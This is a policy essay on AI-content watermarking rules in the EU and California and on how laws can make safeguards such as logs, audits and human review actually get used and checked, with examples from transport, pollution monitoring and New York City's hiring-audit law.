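Here *d* is the chance that the two candidates are different words. The table's figures are for a case where only two words are possible at each step and the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

| Chance of the likelier word | Average score | Words needed to detect half of marked texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.625 | About 90 |
| 90% | 0.545 | About 670 |
| 99% | 0.505 | About 55,000 |

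Real systems run many rounds for each word, so they need less text to detect the watermark, but they have the same weakness. The watermark is faint or absent when the key can affect few choices. Computer code often has only one correct next symbol, a factual sentence may have only one correct name, and a short answer has few words.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required marks on the output of new AI systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The EU did not give this duty the long delay it gave the rules for high-risk systems.

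Providers must ensure that AI-generated audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking requirement is a use mandate, since providers must mark the output. The requirement that content be "detectable" is closer to a capability mandate, because someone must be able to find the mark but nobody has to look for it.

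Deployers have a separate duty to visibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes legal responsibility for it, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. A deployer is by definition a professional user, so a private person who posts a deepfake for fun has no such duty under the Act.

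Much of the detail is in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Providers who sign it promise to put digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark on most content, but only a watermark on plain text. They must offer a free detector, but may limit plain-text detection to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. The stated reason is that text detectors are less reliable and could mislead people.

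The Code has weaker requirements for checking whether the marks work. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their marks against their own benchmarks and "may" involve independent experts. Detection results should be clear to ordinary people, but the Code sets no numerical measure of clarity and makes studies with real users optional. It encourages signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve metadata, but does not require them to.

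The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) states that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. An inspector could therefore spend most of the time confirming that a company ran its own tests. But signatories must also give national authorities access to their marking and detection tools on a reasoned request, so a regulator could probably test the marks itself.

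### California's different route

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers images, video and audio but not text. A provider with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden mark in its output and offer a free detection tool. TechInformed notes that the tool only has to recognise content from the provider's own system, so a negative result does not show that a picture is real. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

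The original Act also required providers to offer a visible label but let users decide whether to add it, and someone making a deceptive picture would be unlikely to do so. A new law, SB 1000, ended this requirement, according to a California Senate analysis of the bill (2026). The law took effect on 30 September 2026 and also removed the million-user threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which describes the tool more accurately.

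California requires more of platforms than the EU does. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must let users inspect the origin of content without leaving the platform, and from 2028 new cameras and other recording devices must mark what they capture (Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), the platforms must detect standard provenance data, show it to users and not remove it.

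| Step | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Embed the mark | Provider must | Provider must, for images, video and audio |
| Keep it | Code encourages platforms to | Large platforms must from 2027 |
| Detect it | Provider must make this possible | Provider must offer a tool, and large platforms must check from 2027 |
| Show the result | Professional users must label deepfakes and some text | Large platforms must from 2027 |

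The platform duty could matter more than the rest of the law. Few people will download a suspicious picture and upload it to a checking site, but many would glance at a notice beside it.

### Which generators mark, and which platforms keep the marks

The best audit of image generators is from 2025, before either law applied, so it provides a baseline rather than a measure of compliance. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used services. They generated at least two images with each, usually of a PhD student and of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files, the documentation and any public code for marks.

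The researchers found machine-readable marks in 19 services, or 38%, and described these as adequate. That seems generous, because five of the 19 marked only some of the images, and the most common method, used by 12 services, was metadata that anyone can easily remove. But the researchers may have missed some marks, because they could test for only two kinds of invisible watermark. Other companies had not released a detector.

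Visible labels were rarer. Nine services added one, but five of these let users avoid it, for instance by paying for a subscription. Only four services, or 8%, always labelled the deepfake.

| How the service gets its model | Services tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Builds its own | 10 | 8 |
| Uses another company's through a paid connection or similar | 15 | 6 |
| Runs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 |
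| Uses someone else's under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

Marks often disappeared when one company built on another's model. Stability AI's own service marked its images, for example, but many services that used its models did not. Article 50 puts the duty on whoever provides the finished service, which includes many small app makers outside the EU, the hardest providers for a European regulator to reach. No comparable audit since August 2026 seems to have been published. Rijsbosch and colleagues have released their tool, so repeating their audit would be fairly easy.

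There is less evidence about platforms. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that social media sites often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, since a photo's metadata can reveal where someone took it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social apps, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. One video is a small test, and platforms may have improved since. But if the result is typical, most marks that depend on metadata never reach viewers.

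### Testing Claude's watermark from outside

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all their text, with no way for users to opt out. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions in response, and many objected that the watermark would make Claude's code worse. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested such claims in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They could not switch the watermark off in Claude, so they used Google's published version of the method on two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

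For each of 500 questions, researchers generated one answer with the watermark and one without. They also generated a second unmarked answer from a different random starting point, to see how much answers vary without a watermark. The watermark changed the prose no more than the new starting point did. Another AI model's quality ratings were tied for most pairs and showed no clear preference overall.

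They also gave the models 364 programming problems, ten times each. With Gemma, 61.8% of the marked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unmarked ones. With Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%, a small but statistically significant loss. The critics' worry about code therefore had some basis for Llama.

Detection was a bigger problem. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and 56–59% of those 400 tokens long. On code it did little better than guessing. Given one marked and one unmarked program, it would score the marked one higher 55–57% of the time. More than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

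Claude's watermark may be easier to detect than the results from Nemecek and colleagues suggest. They used a simple detector that averages the scores, while Google's software also includes one trained for the task. Anthropic could also be running the method at a different strength. But Anthropic says that code carries less of the watermark than other text, and Article 50 requires marking as far as is technically feasible, with no separate exception for code.

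Even a decent detector can lead people to suspect innocent writers. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by a model, with a detector that catches 57% of marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 29 of the 50 and about 10 of the remaining 950, so about a quarter of the flagged students would be innocent. A stricter setting would wrongly flag fewer students but miss more of the essays written by a model.

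The mark also shows only that Claude was probably involved in producing a text, not that Claude was the author, as people may assume. If a student wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it, the English version would be clearly marked because Claude chose every word. An essay that Claude wrote might be unmarked after the student paraphrased it thoroughly.

### Who controls the detector

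Nemecek and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify what companies say about their watermarks. They do not object to watermarking itself. Article 50 does not require independent evaluation of the marks, and it lets the company that embeds a mark also run the only detector for it. That company decides how strong the evidence of a mark must be before the detector flags a text, and who may use the detector. It also decides how to handle disputes, so a person whose writing is wrongly flagged has to appeal to the company that flagged it.

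Even if everyone could use the detector, critics would have no way to confirm Anthropic's claim that its watermark cannot identify a user. A company that gave each customer a separate key could find out who had generated a text by trying the keys one at a time. The text would look the same as if all customers shared a key, so only someone who could inspect how the company manages its keys would know. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, and the published method carries no information about users.

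Access has improved a little since Nemecek and colleagues wrote. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some others can now apply to use a preview of its text detector. Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credentials for free. In August, Google told developers on its forum that its public detector handled images, video and audio, but that no public tool could check text from its hosted Gemini models. An ordinary reader who suspects an AI wrote an article therefore still can't check it for either company's watermark.

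Another reason for this caution, besides the risk of false accusations, is that someone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. But approved researchers could measure how often the detector is wrong with little risk of this, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

Anthropic also says on its page that the watermark may be unreliable on six older models if a developer changes certain settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model picks words. Developers change these settings for ordinary reasons, so some unmarked text will come from people who weren't trying to hide anything. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this gap, which an outside test might otherwise have had to find, but it doesn't estimate how much text is affected.

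### Marking first, checking later

Defenders of these laws can reply that marking has to come first. A detector is useless until there are marks to find, and platforms had little reason to build a display for data that most pictures lacked. American cars had seat belts for 16 years before any state made people wear them. The Code also requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the content that shows which company's tool to use. Until then, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try each company's tool.

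This is a good argument for patience in 2026, but it doesn't show that checking will follow. In the EU, Article 50 doesn't oblige platforms to check for marks. The Commission could impose common rules if it found the Code inadequate, but it has already judged the Code adequate. Nemecek and colleagues describe roughly 190 signatories of the Code as committed to providing detectors, but the European Commission (2026) lists only 95 under the section for providers. The others signed only the part about visible labels.

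Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies. Companies would release matched samples of text with and without the watermark, along with a detector that gives a score instead of a yes or no. They would also disclose their settings, including whether they switch the watermark off for predictable text such as code. Accredited auditors would inspect how companies manage keys and detectors. Everyone would use the same tests, and a common interface would let people query every company's detector.

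The first remedy may already be partly possible without Anthropic's help. The company has added the watermark to models it released before August, so anyone who saved those models' earlier answers could compare them with new ones. The comparison would be rough, since Anthropic may have changed the models in other ways at the same time.

All five remedies would make marks easier to check, but people might still not check them. To find out, researchers would need to know how many checks people run, how often platforms show a notice on marked content, and how many disputed results turn out to be wrong. Companies and platforms could report these figures without revealing their keys, but no law described here clearly requires them to. Researchers can measure part of this by uploading marked pictures to the large platforms after 1 January 2027 and counting how many still have both a readable mark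 and a visible notice. They could also ask some viewers what they think the notice means.

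## How can a law require use, and how can a regulator verify it?

A law can specify who must use a safeguard, when and how often, and it can penalize those who don't. Transport, medicine and aviation security have relied on such rules for years, so the rules' weaknesses are fairly well known.

### Recording, reading and sampling

The law can require a recorder that is on by default, has no off switch, and keeps tamper-evident records. Most lorries over 3.5 tonnes in the EU must have one, called a tachograph, which is sealed and logs driving and rest times so that inspectors can catch drivers who skip their breaks. Some drivers tampered with the sensor instead of the record, using a magnet near the gearbox to make a moving lorry look parked. The device would then store and digitally sign a false entry. Newer tachographs compare the sensor's readings with satellite positions.

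Someone also has to read the record. US health-privacy rules require hospitals to "regularly review" records of activity in their computer systems, including access logs. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid $5.5 million to settle a case in which someone had used a former employee's login for about a year to reach patients' data. The group had logs that could have revealed this, but had not reviewed them regularly. The regulator could enforce the rule, but "regularly" has no fixed meaning, and the settlement came almost five years after the intrusion ended.

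A duty to read records when a defined event occurs is easier to check. In the United States, a drug maker's quality-control unit must review the production records of each batch before the company releases it. The company cannot sell the batch until someone signs for the review, so a signature is always recorded. But the pressure to sell also encourages quick signatures, and a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the records. The event that triggers the duty should also be one that outsiders can see, such as a release, a complaint or a software update. The EU AI Act's duty to suspend a system instead depends on the operator's own suspicion of danger, which outsiders can't see.

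Where there are too many records to read, the law can set a minimum share. An EU directive of 2006 requires member states to check at least 3% of the days worked by the lorry and bus drivers it covers. The weakness of a minimum share is that it doesn't determine which records inspectors choose. Suppose a driver breaks the rules on all 220 working days of a year. If inspectors picked 3% of days independently, they would almost certainly check at least one of them:

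1 − 0.97²²⁰ ≈ 99.9%

But an inspector who stops a lorry usually reads several weeks of the driver's record at once. Checking the same 3% of working days in blocks of 55 would also meet the target, but the driver would face only four draws a year, and the chance of being checked at least once in the year would be about 11% (1 − 0.97⁴).

### Independent readers and planted errors

Many laws that require an outside audit let the company choose and pay its auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat had such a rule for polluting factories. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory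 met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

Randomly assigning monitors can still fail if they can later do business with those they monitor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines private firms that run air-monitoring stations in Chinese cities. Firms were assigned to cities without regard to the cities' characteristics, but some cities later gave other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. Recorded air pollution fell noticeably around the time they signed these contracts. A reform increased such contracts among city officials who were eligible for promotion, but not among those aged 58 or over, which suggests that career incentives played a part. A law on independent auditors should therefore also restrict what other work they can take from the organisations they check.

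A regulator can test the readers by planting errors, much as a drill tests a shutdown system. EU aviation-security rules provide for software that projects images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Planted images may also keep screeners alert by making targets less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of the target objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

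Planted errors work badly if they look artificial, because people learn to recognise them. Tests with physical objects are harder to recognise and can reveal high failure rates. In 2015 US news media reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

Planting errors among an AI system's decisions gives a direct estimate of the share of mistakes a human reviewer catches. A reviewer who finds 45 of 60 planted errors has a detection rate of about 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Most organisations that rely on human oversight do not have this figure.

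### Putting a price on results

The law can charge a company for bad results, as the Surat emissions market did, instead of telling it how to use a safeguard. This requires a way to measure those results, and nobody has one for wrongful job rejections or misleading medical advice. Liability law can make a company pay after harm occurs, but an injured person often can't prove what went wrong inside a complicated product.

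The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, makes this easier. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to Reed Smith, a law firm. Courts must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it is required to disclose, so a manufacturer could lose a case because of a missing log. Courts must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. According to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*, manufacturers may often have to prove in practice that their product was not defective, although Germany's draft law does not formally reverse the burden of proof.

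The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system. It is aimed mainly at those who make or import a product, so a hospital that ignored its system's warnings would face little risk of liability under it.

Driver assistance shows how a presumption could be tied to use. In a *Level 2* system, the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that blaming inattentive drivers will not prevent crashes, because people stop paying attention to automation that works well. A driver whose car has stopped at 999 stop signs will not be ready to brake at the thousandth. A person whose mind has wandered may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening on the road, while a crash can develop in a few seconds.

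When someone attributes a crash to inattention, Koopman would ask whether the car's monitoring system detected that the driver wasn't paying enough attention. If it did, he would ask whether the car reduced the risk, for example by slowing down and, if the driver still didn't respond, stopping somewhere safe. He regards poor monitoring as contributing to the crash. He would also treat sudden swerves or braking that an ordinary driver could not correct as design defects.

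A legislature could turn these questions into a presumption that the manufacturer is liable unless its records show that the car detected the driver's inattention and responded to it. An alert alone should not count as a response, because a manufacturer could then protect itself by making the car beep constantly. The presumption would also need an exception for drivers who deliberately fool the monitor, which Koopman says some do by wearing sunglasses or holding a phone above the steering wheel.

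Current international rules are closer to the approach Koopman criticises. UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, in force since September 2024, requires cars to monitor the driver. According to its text on EUR-Lex, better systems lead drivers to supervise less. But the driver remains responsible for driving. The Next Web's *Toyota’s FSD-like system arrives in 2028, but the driver stays liable* reports that Toyota plans to develop technology capable of driving without supervision but to sell it as a supervised system. The manufacturer of a defective car can still be liable under product law, so the two sets of rules may lead to long disputes over fault.

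### How often does a regulator need to check?

Suppose that in a given year a regulator samples an operator's records with probability *s*. If the operator has neglected a safeguard, the regulator notices with probability *d* and collects a penalty *F*. Neglect saves the operator *g*. The operator will use the safeguard if

s × d × F > g

In the running-cost rule for pollution controls, *s* × *d* is *q*, the chance of a penalty. If neglect saves €100,000, inspectors notice half of the neglect in the records they sample and the penalty is €2 million, the sampling rate must exceed

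100,000 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000,000) = 10%

The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Sampling rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Inspectors notice 90% of neglect | 5.6% |
| Inspectors notice 10% of neglect | 50% |
| The operator can pay only €500,000 | 40% |
| Inspectors also wrongly penalise 10% of the careful operators they sample | 12.5% |

Wrong penalties weaken deterrence because careful operators then have to expect some penalties too, so they gain less by being careful.

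The condition assumes that the operator cares only about average costs, knows all three figures, neglects the safeguard on purpose, and cannot predict or influence the sample. A company that fears bad publicity may comply at a lower sampling rate, while a manager who expects to change jobs before the next inspection may not comply even at a higher one.

In theory, a regulator can always sample less if it raises the penalty. With a penalty of €2 billion, a sampling rate of 0.01% would be enough. But courts would hesitate to impose that penalty for failing to read a log, and at that rate few operators would ever hear of an inspection.

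### Why predictable checks fail

Many American air monitors have measured particles only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that air quality was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute* puts the difference at 1.6%. This small difference is an average over whole areas, where much of the pollution comes from cars and other sources that probably do not change with the schedule.

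The pattern suggests that people were responding to the monitors. Pollution fell briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, so local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. The American Economic Association notes that the places with the largest gaps tended to have wood-product manufacturing and mining. Satellites cannot show which factories changed their behaviour, if any did.

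Under the deterrence condition, inspections deter neglect less when the operator knows the schedule. Checking one day in six samples about 17% of days, well above the 10% in the example. If the example's savings and penalty applied to each day and inspectors picked days at random, the expected penalty for neglect would be about €167,000, more than the €100,000 saved, so the operator would use the safeguard every day. If the operator knows the schedule, *s* is one on the monitored day and zero on the other five. Neglect is then profitable on five days out of six, even though the inspectors do the same amount of work.

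Random dates do not help if the people under scrutiny can switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped working on days when local governments had forecast high pollution. They first studied a Jersey City monitor that officials were suspected of shutting down during a 2013 traffic jam. It collected 33% fewer samples on pollution-alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator of AI systems could similarly check whether gaps in logs coincide with complaints, updates or unusually busy days.

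### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has barred employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. Employers must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit, which compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity.

The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers may have broken the law, not used such tools, or decided that their tools didn't count. An outsider could not tell which, so Wright and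 colleagues called the result "null compliance".

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. That protects applicants from biased software, but they may face biased recruiters instead.

In December 2025, the State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for it, handled complaints and reviewed employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints and received only two in that period. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and three quarters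 of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. If all 17 were real, the department found only about 6% of them.

That detection rate would make deterrence very hard. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could therefore owe at most

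500 + 249 × 1,500 = $374,000

Suppose that skipping the audit saves an employer $20,000 a year, an invented figure. If the city's reviews detected one in 17 violations, it would have to review more than 90% of covered employers each year to make skipping the audit unprofitable, even if it always collected the maximum fine. If its reviews detected half of the violations, it would need to review about 11%. Better inspectors would therefore deter more violations than higher fines would, but the city would also need to know which employers are covered.

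The audits have weaknesses too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises official guidance that appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and employers. The invented figures below show why this is a problem.

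| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Office | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.67 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The merged figures show no difference between men and women, although the tool strongly favours men for one job and women for the other. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to act even on a bad audit result, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Illinois has a more direct rule: since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Banning discrimination itself leaves less room for empty audits, but someone still has to detect it.

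The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. At a City Council hearing in October, Levine outlined an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. These changes make it more likely that the city will check employers, but they do not by themselves change who decides whether an employer is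 covered.

### Turning a logging duty into a use mandate

A rule that only requires a system to have a logging feature might read, "The system shall be capable of automatically recording events." The table shows an illustrative redraft for employers that use AI to rank job applicants. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Redrafted duty |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants. An employer that considers itself exempt must file its reasons with the regulator. |
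| What must run? | The employer must keep logging on whenever it uses the system, and must report any gap longer than an hour within three days. |
| Who reads? | A named person who took no part in the decisions and has authority to suspend the system. |
| When? | Once a month, on a date the regulator picks at random, and within seven days of a complaint or a major update. |
| How much? | 100 decisions a month, or all of them if there are fewer. The regulator draws them at random and adds ten cases with planted errors. |
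| What triggers action? | Four or more real errors in the sample, or four or more missed planted errors. |
| What action? | After too many real errors, the employer suspends the system until it has found and fixed the cause. After too many missed planted errors, a different person reads the sample again within a week. |
| What proof is kept? | A tamper-evident record of the sample, the reader's judgment of each case before and after seeing the AI's ranking, and any action taken. The employer keeps it for two years. |

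The threshold of four errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the system makes mistakes in 1% of decisions and the reader spots them all, a monthly sample of 100 will reach the threshold by chance about once in four and a half years. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the sample will reach it in about 74% of months. But if the reader spots only three quarters of those errors, that falls to about 52%, so the planted cases are needed to show how far to trust the count.

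To verify the work, the regulator can compare its own list of sampled cases with the employer's record and then reread ten of the cases. Ten cases are too few to estimate one employer's error rate, but rereading ten from each of hundreds of employers would show which readers regularly miss things. The regulator can also check whether employers that claim an exemption advertise for staff who use ranking software or appear on the software companies' customer lists.

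### Objections to the redraft

Reading 110 cases a month at six minutes each takes 11 hours. For an employer that makes 15,000 decisions a month, the sample is less than 1% of them, while an employer that makes 150 has to read two thirds. This imbalance is hard to avoid because the number of cases needed to detect a given error rate depends little on the size of the company. The law could let small employers spread the sample over a quarter, though they would find problems later. It could also let a software provider pool the records of many small customers, but merged data can hide bias, so the provider would have to report each type of job separately.

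Requiring employees to read logs also means monitoring people. The log contains applicants' personal details, and the record proving that an employee read it shows how that employee spends the working day. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employee's private messages, the European Court of Human Rights said that courts should consider whether an employer gave notice of monitoring and whether a less intrusive method was possible. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees. The redraft could address some of these concerns by replacing names with codes and barring employers from using reading times to discipline staff. Airlines accept a similar limit on their use of flight data. The employer, which decides how much time the reader gets, would then bear the penalty for careless reading.

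A reader can still click through the sample without reading it, but anyone who approves everything will miss all ten planted errors. The regulator also has to count wrong flags, because a reader could catch all ten by flagging everything. Planted cases based on real past mistakes, with names and details changed, would be harder to recognise than invented ones. These checks will show when a reader has stopped reading, but they won't make a bored reader think carefully.

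The figures may also become targets. Chinese cities once had to report a certain number of "blue-sky days", when an air-pollution index was 100 or lower. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found in *Effortless Perfection* (2014) that about half of the cities they studied reported suspiciously many days just below the limit. Under the redraft, a reader who has already found three errors has a reason to treat a doubtful fourth as a difference of opinion. The law could weaken that incentive by penalising employers for errors that their own reader missed and the regulator found. An employer that honestly reported a bad month would pay only for the repair.
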